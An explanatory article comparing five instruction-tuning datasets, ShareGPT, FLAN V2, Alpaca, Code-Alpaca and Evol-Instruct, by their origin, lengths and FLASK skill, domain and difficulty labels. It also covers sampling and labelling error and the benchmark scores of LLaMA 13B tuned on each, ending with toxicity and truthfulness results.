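# How ShareGPT, FLAN V2, Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and Evol-Instruct differ, and what that does to models tuned on them

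## Instruction tuning and the five datasets

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on written requests paired with the answers it should give, so that it responds to people instead of just continuing their text. Technical papers often call it supervised fine-tuning, and developers usually do it soon after the main training on web text. Five open collections of such pairs became standard material in 2022 and 2023: FLAN V2, Alpaca, Code-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct. They differ in who wrote the requests, who or what wrote the answers, how hard the requests are and how long the answers run. Models trained on them also differ, but since any two of the datasets differ in several respects at once, it takes some care to tell which difference in the data causes which difference in the model.

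### From continuing text to answering

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) in a text. If a user types "What is the capital of Peru?", the model produces whatever would plausibly follow that line in a document. That may be "Lima", or it may be "What is the capital of Chile?", because quiz questions often come in lists.

Base models often contain the knowledge needed to answer a question even when they don't reliably follow instructions. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA 13B, a base model Meta released in 2023, on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It scored 42.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But they left the untuned LLaMA models out of their test of open-ended requests because these models follow instructions poorly without carefully written prompts.

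Instruction tuning continues training a base model on pairs of instructions and responses. It differs from older kinds of fine-tuning mainly in its data, as NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* explains. An older classifier might be fine-tuned on thousands of film reviews, each with a label such as "positive", and learn only that task. Instruction data also state the task ("Decide whether this review is favourable"), and a model trained on many such instructions can follow new ones.

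### Which tokens count

During training the model reads the instruction and the response as one sequence. Wang and colleagues put a marker before each user message, another before each response, and an end marker after each response. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for all others. The lower the probability the model assigns to a response token, the more that token adds to the loss.

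For example, the instruction might be "Name a primary colour." and the response "Red." For simplicity, this example counts each word and each full stop as one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Part of the sequence | Mask | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name / a / primary / colour / . | instruction | 0 | any | 0 |
| Red | response | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
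| . | response | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| end marker | response | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss for this pair is 1.83. Training then adjusts the parameters so that "Red", the full stop and the end marker all become more probable after this instruction. The model isn't trained to predict the words "Name a primary colour", but every probability in the lower rows depends on them. So the model learns to produce the responses when it is given the instructions.

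A model learns much about response length from the end marker. In the example, it learns to stop after two tokens. If the response had gone on to explain why painters and physicists count different colours as primary, the target after the first full stop would have been the start of another sentence instead of the end marker. A dataset with thousands of brief answers therefore trains a model to stop early.

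In a conversation with several turns, the loss covers every response, each conditioned on the whole exchange before it, and the mask excludes all the user's messages from the loss. Longer responses contribute more terms to the sum, so an average ShareGPT response (358 tokens) contributes about eleven times as many as an average FLAN V2 response (31 tokens).

Measurements of tuned models roughly fit this account. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared the length of responses in several training sets with the length of the answers that Llama 2 7B, LLaMA's successor, wrote after training on each. Alpaca's responses averaged 270 and the model's answers 417. The figures were 358 and 494 for Dolly, a set written by Databricks employees, and 523 and 542 for a simplified version of LIMA, a set of 1,000 curated examples. (The paper labels the units as tokens, but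 the first two figures match character counts published elsewhere.) Longer training responses went with longer answers, but these are only three datasets, and they differ in much besides length.

Longer training responses do not always make a model write longer answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained one model on LIMA and another on the thousand Alpaca examples with the longest responses. LIMA's responses were more than twice as long as those in the Alpaca selection, but the two models wrote answers of similar length.

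Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from the responses it is tuned on, beyond their length and manner. The 2023 paper that introduced LIMA proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis": a model's abilities come mostly from its original training, and instruction tuning only guides it towards a certain style, persona and way of following instructions. Wang and colleagues found that scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding varied greatly with the choice of dataset, and concluded that imitating another model's responses can bring real improvement if the data cover a wide range of skills. The two positions are closer than they sound, because if a base model can already solve a problem but rarely approaches it the right way, a dataset that teaches the right way will raise its score without adding knowledge.

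### The five datasets

Google researchers released FLAN V2 in 2022. They built it by adding written instructions to existing academic datasets for tasks such as translation, question answering and classification. Its answers are the short reference answers from those datasets.

Stanford University followed with Alpaca in March 2023. It contains 52,000 instructions and responses that OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 wrote. According to NLP News, generating them cost less than $500.

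Code-Alpaca, which Sahil Chaudhary published in 2023, applies Alpaca's method to programming tasks.

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. It became a training set in March 2023, when the developers of the Vicuna chatbot tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 of those conversations.

Evol-Instruct dates from April 2023. *WizardLM* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's instructions over four rounds, mostly to make them harder, and then answered the rewritten instructions.

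The table gives their sizes and average lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Origin of the instructions | Teacher model | Examples | Turns per conversation | Mean prompt length | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | Academic datasets with human-written instructions | None | 100,000 (a sample) | 1.0 | 355.7 | 31.2 |
| Alpaca | Model-written, from 175 human-written seed tasks | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 27.8 | 64.6 |
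| Code-Alpaca | Model-written, by Alpaca's method | text-davinci-003 | 20,022 | 1.0 | 35.6 | 67.8 |
| ShareGPT | Users of chat systems | Various, chiefly ChatGPT | 168,864 | 3.2 | 71.0 | 357.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | Alpaca's instructions, rewritten by ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 250,000 (70,000 used in training) | 1.0 | 123.0 | 348.5 |

The lengths in the first four rows come from Wang and colleagues. Those for Evol-Instruct come from *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), which repeats figures from *Reflection-Tuning* (2023). The two sources' counts are close enough to share a table. For Alpaca, *Selective Reflection-Tuning* reports a mean response of 65.5 tokens and a mean instruction of 20.7, compared with 64.6 and 27.8 in the table. As a further check, *Crystal* (2024) reports mean responses of 67.7 tokens for Code-Alpaca and 365.8 for ShareGPT.

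Responses in ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct are about 350 tokens long, while those in FLAN V2, Alpaca and Code-Alpaca are only a few dozen. FLAN V2 has the longest prompts and the shortest responses, because many of its academic tasks involve reading a passage and answering with a word or phrase. Alpaca and Code-Alpaca have the same teacher model and almost the same prompt and response lengths, so they are the best matched pair for studying the effect of subject matter, though Alpaca has more than twice as many examples.

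The datasets differ even more in total volume than in average length. If ShareGPT's mean length is per reply, as its close agreement with *Crystal* suggests, the set contains roughly 190 million response tokens (168,864 examples × 3.2 turns × 357.8 tokens). The FLAN V2 sample and Alpaca have a little over three million each. A model trained on all of ShareGPT would then have about sixty times as much text to imitate as one trained on Alpaca, and an advantage over the Alpaca model could come from quantity alone.

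The five datasets are also not independent of one another. Evol-Instruct is built directly from Alpaca, and Code-Alpaca uses Alpaca's method. ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct both contain ChatGPT's style of writing, which ShareGPT takes from real conversations and Evol-Instruct from responses to machine-generated requests.

All five datasets are now mainly predecessors of larger collections. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, November 2023) combined them in a single training set, using Alpaca's instructions with new responses from GPT-4. *Tulu 3* (2024) continued this line of work.

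### Several versions under one name

Two studies that report training on "ShareGPT" may have used different data. The Vicuna developers never released their exact set, so Wang and colleagues used a public reproduction. They cut long conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, which is why their count of 168,864 exceeds Vicuna's 70,000. Ivison and colleagues took the same reproduction, allowed blocks about twice as long and got 114,046 examples. *NEFTune* (2023) split the conversations into pieces closer to a single turn to save memory. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) measured a copy in which instructions averaged 264 tokens, nearly four times the figure in the table, and responses averaged 318.

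The FLAN V2 data used for tuning depends on how the full collection is sampled. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of 44 collections of tuning data, counted 9.8 million examples from 450 datasets in the full collection. For the sample in the table, which is about one per cent of that total, Ivison and colleagues drew 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from the part of the collection that contains step-by-step reasoning. A model's ability at arithmetic may well depend on how much of that part a sample includes.

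Evol-Instruct has at least two versions. Most early studies used the 70,000 examples that WizardLM was trained on. A second version has "196k" in its name, but the model page for LLM360's AmberChat lists it at 143,000 rows, and Mahari and colleagues counted 213,000 examples across two Evol-Instruct datasets. Alpaca also has an original and a cleaned version.

The audit by Mahari and colleagues measured all five collections in characters. Mean responses were 128 characters for FLAN, 196 for Code-Alpaca, 270 for Alpaca, about 1,000 for ShareGPT and about 2,000 for Evol-Instruct. The collections split into the same short and long groups as in the table, despite the different unit and versions, but the order within each group changes. In the audit, Evol-Instruct's responses are longer than ShareGPT's, and Alpaca's are longer than Code-Alpaca's, whose programs break into more tokens per character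 than ordinary English does. The audit's average of 505 characters for Alpaca's prompts looks wrong, or at least counts something different, because it would mean 18 characters per token. *CASTILLO* (2025) found that 99% of the prompts in the cleaned edition have fewer than 114 tokens, which fits the much lower figure in the table.

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the study that compared all five datasets directly, graded one LLaMA 13B model tuned on each dataset, skill by skill. It credits all five models to Wang and colleagues, but the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues list do not include Evol-Instruct. It is therefore also unclear which version of Evol-Instruct that model was tuned on, and its results need more caution than those for the other four.

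### The tests that recur

Most experiments on these datasets report scores from the same few tests.

- MMLU measures factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- GSM8K, which some papers shorten to GSM, measures arithmetic reasoning with school word problems; only the final number counts.
- HumanEval, or Codex-Eval, measures programming with 164 Python functions that the model must complete so that they run correctly.
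- TydiQA measures reading and question answering in 11 languages, usually with the relevant passage supplied.
- MT-Bench measures conversation with 80 questions and a follow-up to each; GPT-4 grades every answer out of ten.
- AlpacaEval measures open-ended helpfulness as a win rate on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- ToxiGen measures how often a model writes hateful text about particular groups when a prompt invites it to, so lower scores are better.
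- TruthfulQA measures how often a model's answers are both true and informative on questions that invite common misconceptions.

AlpacaEval scores should be compared only within the same version of the benchmark. The original compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, and Wang and colleagues found that a LLaMA 7B model tuned on Alpaca won 21.4% of those comparisons. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a far stronger model, as the opponent, and Zhao and colleagues quote a leaderboard score of 2.59% for Alpaca 7B.

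Another weakness of tests judged by a model is that the judge tends to favor longer answers and answers in a style like its own, as Ye and colleagues note. Responses average 31 tokens in FLAN V2 and 358 in ShareGPT, so the bias toward length alone could make a model tuned on ShareGPT score higher than one tuned on FLAN V2, even if both had the same knowledge.

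## Abilities, domains and difficulty in samples of 200 instructions

Ye and colleagues drew 200 random instructions from each of the five datasets and had GPT-4 label the skills each one calls on, its subject and the knowledge it requires. The labels come from FLASK, a scheme the researchers designed for grading models' answers to test questions and then reused to describe training data.

### Skills, domains and difficulty levels

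FLASK groups twelve skills under four primary abilities. Ye and colleagues adapted the skills from an earlier classification for question answering and reading comprehension to suit open-ended requests.

| Primary ability | Skill | What a good response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Thinking | Logical Robustness | Reasoning that holds in general, without contradictions or missed edge cases |
| Logical Thinking | Logical Correctness | The right final answer, where the instruction has a definite one |
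| Logical Thinking | Logical Efficiency | No redundant steps and, for code, a fast algorithm |
| Background Knowledge | Factuality | Accurate and relevant facts with reliable support |
| Background Knowledge | Commonsense Understanding | A correct grasp of how the everyday world works |
| Problem Handling | Comprehension | Attention to every requirement, stated or implied |
| Problem Handling | Insightfulness | Original ideas or interpretations |
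| Problem Handling | Completeness | Enough breadth and detail |
| Problem Handling | Metacognition | Awareness of uncertainty and of the model's own limits |
| User Alignment | Readability | Clear organisation |
| User Alignment | Conciseness | No unnecessary information |
| User Alignment | Harmlessness | No bias, and attention to risks to the user's safety |

The definition of Logical Robustness includes edge cases in programs, and that of Logical Efficiency includes time complexity, or how fast a program's running time grows with the size of its input. A collection of programming tasks will therefore have a large share of Logical Thinking almost by definition.

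Metacognition is hard to assign as a skill label because a question beyond one model's abilities may be easy for another. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4's abilities as the standard and applied the label mainly to questions about the future and questions that a text model can't properly answer, such as whether it likes the taste of pizza.

The ten domains are Humanities, Language, Social Science, History, Culture, Technology, Coding, Math, Natural Science and Health. Ye and colleagues adapted them from Wikipedia's categories, made Coding a separate domain because it is important for language models, and divided the ten into 38 sub-domains. Technology consists of agriculture, marketing, management, electronics and engineering, so a request for a marketing plan falls under Technology, while a question about business or finance falls under Social Science. Language has only two sub-domains, poetry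 and literature. Translation and grammar correction have no sub-domain, but GPT-4 presumably put many such tasks under Language.

Ye and colleagues defined difficulty as the amount of domain knowledge an instruction requires, on a five-level scale, because they wanted a definition that depended as little as possible on the labeller's own education. GPT-4 received separate definitions and examples for Math, Coding and everything else. The table paraphrases the examples.

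| Level | General example | Math example | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple lifestyle knowledge | What people call a second-year college student | Work out 4/2 × 2 + 8 − 4 | Print "Hello World" |
| 2. Advanced lifestyle knowledge | Who was US president when Bill Clinton was born | Find an average in a word problem about a skipping contest | Swap two numbers |
| 3. Formal education knowledge | What the authors of the US Constitution mainly wanted in 1787 | Find the sum of three positive integers from one equation | Sort a list of zeros and ones |
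| 4. Major-level knowledge | How a terminally ill patient first reacts, according to Kübler-Ross | Count the angles from 0° up to 990° whose sine is −0.31 | Find two palindromes within a string that share no position and have the largest product of lengths |
| 5. Expert-level knowledge | How a court will rule on a manslaughter charge after a nightclub's pier collapsed | Prove a theorem about Fourier series | Find the longest increasing subsequence whose neighbouring elements differ by at most *k* |

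"Major-level" means the knowledge of a university student majoring in the subject, though the sine problem is school trigonometry. The scale is also less uniform than its labels suggest, because the Math and Coding definitions cover reasoning steps and edge cases as well as knowledge, while the general ones mostly don't. Sorting zeros and ones and explaining the aims of the Constitution are both level 3, but they may not be equally difficult. When one dataset is mostly code and another mostly isn't, a comparison of their difficulty depends on how well the separate definitions match.

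### How GPT-4 assigned the labels

The code that Ye and colleagues published makes three passes over the data, first for domains, then for skills and then for difficulty. The definitions of difficulty depend on whether an instruction counts as Math or Coding, so it makes sense to label domains first, but a wrong domain label can lead to a difficulty level based on the wrong definitions.

To label skills, GPT-4 reads the instruction, a reference answer and descriptions of all twelve skills, then picks the three most essential ones. In early trials, its choices depended partly on the order of the skills, so the researchers shuffled them for every instruction.

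Ye and colleagues at first set no limit on the number of skills per instruction. Most instructions received the readability and comprehension labels, since nearly every answer should be readable and nearly every request requires comprehension. Labels this common don't help distinguish a logic problem from a request for a LinkedIn profile summary, where readability is especially important. After trying different settings, they found that three skills per instruction gave the best balance between labelling the universal skills everywhere and missing them where they mattered. The limit didn't solve the problem entirely, since Comprehension remained the most common skill in FLASK's own test set.

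An invented instruction shows how the labelling works:

> Write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and explain it so that a ten-year-old could follow.

The domain is Coding. The difficulty is probably level 2, since the program is simple and takes only a few steps of reasoning, like swapping two numbers.

The skills are harder to choose because at least five could apply. The function must return the right number (Logical Correctness). It should handle a list with only one element or one where the largest number occurs twice (Logical Robustness). It could go through the list once instead of sorting it (Logical Efficiency). The request has two parts (Comprehension), and the explanation must suit a child (Readability).

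A sensible choice would be Logical Correctness, Logical Robustness and Readability, which gives two labels to Logical Thinking and one to User Alignment. Replacing Logical Robustness with Comprehension could also be defended, and would leave Logical Thinking with a single label. Consistent labelling habits can distort the results far more than isolated mistakes. In a sample of 200 instructions with 600 skill labels, making this substitution once changes the share of Logical Thinking by only a sixth of a percentage point. But if GPT-4 made it for every instruction in a programming dataset, the share would drop from two-thirds to one-third.

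The example also shows that the difficulty level does not measure complexity, the number of separate requirements in an instruction. Suppose the user added that every variable name must have five letters, that every line needs a comment, that the explanation must stay under 100 words and that it should end with a joke. A model would be more likely to miss a requirement, but the instruction would remain at level 2 because it would demand the same knowledge of programming. Complexity needs its own measure, such as a count of tags that describe what the instruction asks for.

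Every instruction receives three skill labels, whether it is "What is 2 + 3?" or a request for a business plan, so the ability shares show relative emphasis and not how many abilities an instruction needs. The four abilities also have different baselines because they contain different numbers of skills. If GPT-4 picked skills at random, Problem Handling would receive a third of the labels on average, Logical Thinking and User Alignment a quarter each, and Background Knowledge a sixth. Background Knowledge has only two skills, so its share could not exceed two-thirds even in a dataset of only trivia questions.

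### The five datasets compared

Ye and colleagues present the shares as charts and describe the main differences in words, without percentages.

| Dataset | Emphasis among the abilities | Domains with a large share | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | Similar to ShareGPT | Language | Relatively low |
| Alpaca | Problem Handling and User Alignment | Language | Relatively low |
| Code-Alpaca | Mainly Logical Thinking | Coding and Technology | Moderate |
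| ShareGPT | Similar to FLAN V2 | Coding and Technology | Moderate |
| Evol-Instruct | More on Logical Thinking and Problem Handling | Coding and Technology | Highest |

They also chart the twelve skills separately, but they draw no conclusions about individual skills.

FLAN V2 and ShareGPT require the four abilities in similar proportions, which is the least expected result because the two datasets differ in origin, domain, difficulty and response length. The model tuned on FLAN V2 scored below the others on most FLASK skills. If the ability shares are nearly the same, they can't easily explain the gap between that model and the one tuned on ShareGPT.

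Evol-Instruct is a rewriting of Alpaca, and the rewriting seems to have changed the domains and abilities covered as well as the difficulty. Alpaca has a large share of Language and an emphasis on User Alignment, while Evol-Instruct has large shares of Coding and Technology and puts more weight on Logical Thinking. If a model tuned on Evol-Instruct does better than one tuned on Alpaca, the different subject matter could be a cause, as could the harder instructions, the change of teacher model and the longer responses.

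GPT-4 rated Code-Alpaca's instructions as more difficult than Alpaca's, which also complicates the comparison between the two datasets, otherwise the best matched pair for studying subject matter. The difference may be real, or it may come from the separate definitions for Coding. Either way, a gap between models tuned on the two datasets isn't necessarily an effect of learning to program.

ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct are a better pair for testing the effect of difficulty, because both have large shares of Coding and Technology and contain long responses, mostly from ChatGPT. Evol-Instruct's instructions are more difficult, but they also require a different mix of abilities, and the dataset has no multi-turn conversations.

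The two datasets with large shares of Language instructions have relatively low difficulty, while the three with large shares of Coding and Technology have moderate or high difficulty. With only five datasets, comparing their averages cannot fully separate the effect of harder instructions from the effect of more technical ones. An experiment would have to vary difficulty within a single domain.

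A "large proportion" could mean very different shares in the two datasets. Nearly all of Code-Alpaca should fall under Coding, while 30% would already be a large share for ShareGPT, whose users could ask about anything. ShareGPT's technology questions may also have little to do with computers, since Technology includes marketing and management.

### Sampling error

If a share $p$ of all the instructions in a dataset belongs to some domain, the share in a random sample of $n$ instructions will usually be a little higher or lower. The typical size of the deviation is the standard error:

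$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of samples, a domain's share falls within 1.96 standard errors of its share of the full dataset. For a domain that makes up half the dataset and a sample of 200, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200} = 0.035$, so the margin is about 7 percentage points either way.

A comparison between two datasets has a wider margin, because both samples contribute error. If both true shares are near 50%, it is

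$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 points. The margins are narrower for smaller shares.

| True share | Margin for one dataset | Margin for a difference between two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| 25% | ±6.0 points | ±8.5 points |
| 50% | ±6.9 points | ±9.8 points |

A sample of 200 instructions describes the 250,000 examples of Evol-Instruct about as precisely as the 20,022 of Code-Alpaca, because the size of the full dataset has almost no effect on precision.

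For abilities, each instruction has three skill labels. If those labels were unrelated, 200 instructions would give 600 separate observations, and the margin for a share of 50% would fall to 4 points. But an instruction that needs one Logical Thinking skill often needs another, as the Python example did, so the labels partly repeat the same information. The margin for an ability is therefore probably between 4 and 7 points, and the margin for a difference between two datasets between 6 and 10.

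Errors of this size are too small to explain the large differences. Code-Alpaca's emphasis on Logical Thinking can't plausibly be due to sampling, given what the dataset contains and how the skills are worded. Smaller differences between individual domains are less reliable. Five datasets form ten pairs, which gives 100 possible comparisons across ten domains. Even if all five datasets had the same composition, about five of the 100 would exceed the 95% margin by chance.

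Samples of 200 instructions can establish a large difference between datasets more easily than a similarity. If 30% of one dataset and 37% of another belong to the same domain, the difference between two such samples would exceed the margin of error only about one time in three. So the ability shares of FLAN V2 and ShareGPT could differ by several percentage points without the samples showing it.

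Average difficulty has a margin too. The levels of FLASK's 1,700 test questions have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.3. If the levels in the training sets vary about as much, the margin for a difference between two means is

$$1.96 \times 1.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{200}} \approx 0.25$$

or a quarter of a level. The ranking of the datasets is safe from sampling error where the gaps are clearly wider than that. Alpaca and Evol-Instruct, at opposite ends of the ranking, are the likeliest to pass.

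The researchers could have afforded larger samples. They would have needed about 2,100 instructions from each dataset to reduce the margin of error for a difference between two datasets from 10 points to 3. Ye and colleagues put the cost of grading an answer with GPT-4 at six cents per query. If a labelling query cost the same, three passes over samples of that size from all five datasets would have cost a little under $2,000. Later projects labelled whole datasets, which removes sampling error but not mistakes in the labels.

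### Errors in the labels

Ye and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels on 200 of FLASK's test questions. They recruited ten students at KAIST, the South Korean university where the researchers worked, and three students judged each question's labels. The students accepted 95.22% of the skill labels and 81.32% of the domain labels.

Accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one independently. A student who would have put a question about the ethics of advertising under Humanities might still accept Social Science as reasonable. Students could also mark a skill label as irrelevant, but the acceptance rate doesn't count relevant skills that GPT-4 missed. Each instruction has three skill labels, so an acceptance rate of 95.22% per label means that about 14% of instructions have at least one doubtful label, if the errors occur independently.

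The domain labels are the least reliable of the three. The students rejected nearly one in five, which would be about 37 in a sample of 200, while a sampling margin of 7 points corresponds to 14 instructions. Random mistakes would mainly make the datasets look more alike than they are, but mistakes in one direction could create differences that don't exist. Confusion between Coding and Technology matters less, because Ye and colleagues report those two domains together.

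For difficulty, the students gave their own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.774 with GPT-4's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The students agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.540, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a constant shift between raters lowers alpha but not correlation. GPT-4 could rate every question one level too high and still correlate perfectly with people. Such a shift wouldn't change the ranking of the datasets, but one that affected only code would raise Code-Alpaca above Alpaca without any real difference in difficulty.

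GPT-4 may also have rated some instructions as more difficult because they were longer. Evol-Instruct's prompts are on average more than four times as long as Alpaca's, which might have inflated its difficulty rating. But FLAN V2 has the longest prompts of the five datasets and still received a low rating, which is evidence against a strong effect.

These reliability figures all come from test questions and may not hold for training data. FLASK's test set draws on 120 sources, including academic collections, 80 questions from the Vicuna project and 216 from WizardLM, so its kinds of task are fairly similar to those in FLAN V2 and Evol-Instruct. But Ye and colleagues designed FLASK for single instructions in English, and ShareGPT's conversations average 3.2 turns. The domain and difficulty of a message such as "Now make it shorter" depend on the messages before it. If GPT-4 labelled only the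 opening message, it would have missed any later requests. FLAN V2's translation tasks also fit poorly into an English-only scheme.

The reference answers could also have affected the labels. For test questions, GPT-4 was given an answer when it chose the skills. If it was also given the training responses, a one-word FLAN V2 response might have led it to choose Logical Correctness, and a long ShareGPT response to the same question might have led it to choose Completeness. The skill labels would then partly describe the responses, making it harder to separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of its answer.

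Even accurate labels describe only what an instruction appears to require. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) instead estimated which of a model's parameters matter most for each of ten abilities, selectively disabled them, and measured how much each ability contributes to the model's score on a benchmark. In tests of three instruction-tuned models on ten benchmarks, datasets with similar labels relied on different mixtures of abilities. These were test sets and the ten abilities aren't FLASK's, but the finding is a reason not to assume that FLAN V2 and ShareGPT exercise the same abilities just because their label shares are similar. *Benchmark Profiling* also found that improvement across many skills raises scores on code-generation benchmarks, while narrow training in one domain raises them only modestly. If the same holds for training tasks, Code-Alpaca's instructions draw on more than the Logical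 Thinking that dominates their labels.

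## The same base model trained on each dataset

The labels describe only what each dataset contains. To measure what a model gains or loses from each, researchers tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and give every copy the same tests.

### LLaMA 13B after one dataset each

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B separately on twelve datasets, including all five covered here except Evol-Instruct. They put every dataset into the same chat format and trained all of the model's parameters for two epochs (passes through the data). The datasets differed in size, so the ShareGPT model saw more than eight times as many examples as the Code-Alpaca model. The scores therefore reflect the size of each dataset as well as its content.

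The tests include BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. TydiQA scores are F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against text-davinci-003, and the remaining scores are percentages of correct answers.

| LLaMA 13B | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
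| Untuned | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

No dataset came first on every test. Among these four, FLAN V2 gave the best scores on MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, and by far the worst on HumanEval and AlpacaEval. ShareGPT gave the best scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval but the lowest on TydiQA.

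The model tuned on ShareGPT has the highest average over the six tests, 42.0, while the models tuned on the other three datasets average between 29.0 and 30.1. Most of that lead comes from AlpacaEval. Over the other five tests, ShareGPT averages 36.3, FLAN V2 35.1, Code-Alpaca 32.9 and Alpaca 30.4. The untuned model averages 33.6, so tuning on Alpaca or Code-Alpaca made the model slightly worse on average on these five tests.

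Some of the gaps are too small to be reliable. Wang and colleagues used only 200 of GSM8K's questions, and HumanEval has 164 problems. By the earlier formula for comparing two samples, the margin of error is about 8 points for two models that each solve 20% of 200 questions, and about 10 points for two that each solve 30% of 164 problems. The true margins are probably narrower because all the models answered the same questions. MMLU has over 14,000 questions, so even a two-point gap there is reliable.

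By this standard, ShareGPT's gain on GSM8K (25 more correct answers than the untuned model) and FLAN V2's loss on HumanEval are safe findings. Alpaca's loss on GSM8K is ten questions and could be chance. Code-Alpaca's gain on HumanEval is only about nine problems, but it is unlikely to be chance, because Wang and colleagues also tuned the smaller LLaMA 7B on Code-Alpaca and its score rose from 20.5 to 28.2.

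### Ability or form of answer

Wang and colleagues also ran several of the tests with different settings. For MMLU, they put five solved examples in the prompt, where the first table has none. For GSM8K and BBH, they had the models answer directly, while the scores above come from prompts with examples of step-by-step reasoning. For HumanEval, they measured the share of problems a model solves with a single program, while in the scores above a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

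| LLaMA 13B | MMLU, five examples | GSM8K, answer only | BBH, answer only | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 46.4 | 7.0 | 37.1 | 16.2 |
| FLAN V2 | 51.2 | 3.0 | 41.7 | 9.0 |
| Alpaca | 46.9 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 14.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | 44.3 | 4.5 | 35.9 | 21.3 |
| ShareGPT | 47.7 | 6.0 | 23.1 | 16.1 |

Training on ShareGPT raised the MMLU score by 7.0 points when the prompt had no examples but by only 1.3 when it had five. For FLAN V2, the gains were 8.3 and 4.8 points. The examples show an untuned model what a question and its answer look like, so most of ShareGPT's gain without them probably came from practice in answering questions, not new knowledge.

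Tuning on ShareGPT greatly improved the model's GSM8K score when it could write out its reasoning, but not when it had to answer directly. On BBH, its direct-answer score fell by 14 points, possibly because the model started explaining where the test expected only an answer.

Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT have nearly equal programming scores in the first table, 34.2 and 34.1. But with one attempt per problem, tuning on Code-Alpaca improves on the untuned model by 5.1 points, while tuning on ShareGPT gives no improvement. The ShareGPT model was more likely than the untuned model to produce at least one working program in ten varied attempts, which matters less to a user who asks once.

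The fall in TydiQA from 43.2 to 30.5 after training on ShareGPT looks like forgetting. Most of the twelve datasets contain little or no text in languages other than English, and most lowered the TydiQA score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models lost some of their multilingual ability because the data had so little of this text, and that the losses on GSM8K came from a shortage of step-by-step reasoning.

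Other results from the same study suggest that longer answers also lower the score. TydiQA expects a short answer taken from the passage, and F1 goes down when an answer contains extra words, even if it includes the right phrase. Wang and colleagues also tuned LLaMA 13B on GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4. These answers average 162 tokens, compared with 65 in Alpaca, and the model tuned on them scored 23.5 on TydiQA, compared with 31.1 for the model tuned on Alpaca. The two datasets have the same instructions, so the language of the requests can't explain the gap. The score also fell, to 33.4, for the model tuned on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in many languages with answers of more than 200 tokens.

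Larger models lost even more after training on ShareGPT. The 30B LLaMA model fell from 55.3 to 34.6 and the 65B model from 56.8 to 31.6, leaving both hardly better than the 13B model. If the scores depended mainly on how much of each language a model retained, the larger models should have kept some of their lead. Long answers, however, would lower all the scores to a similar level. Counting how often the right phrase appears anywhere in an answer would help distinguish wordiness from forgetting. Without that count, the 13-point loss is better evidence that ShareGPT changed how the model answers than that it made it forget languages.

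### Toxicity and truthfulness

Scores differed most on ToxiGen. The 13B model wrote toxic text for 82.6% of the prompts before tuning, 92.0% after tuning on Code-Alpaca and 2.5% after tuning on ShareGPT. The table also includes results for LLaMA 7B and splits the TruthfulQA score into its two parts.

| Model | ToxiGen 13B | ToxiGen 7B | TruthfulQA 13B: true and informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
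| Untuned | 82.6 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 | 95.1 |
| FLAN V2 | 61.4 | 77.5 | 33.4 | 42.1 | 91.2 |
| Alpaca | 58.1 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | 92.0 | 84.3 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 98.9 |
| ShareGPT | 2.5 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 91.2 |

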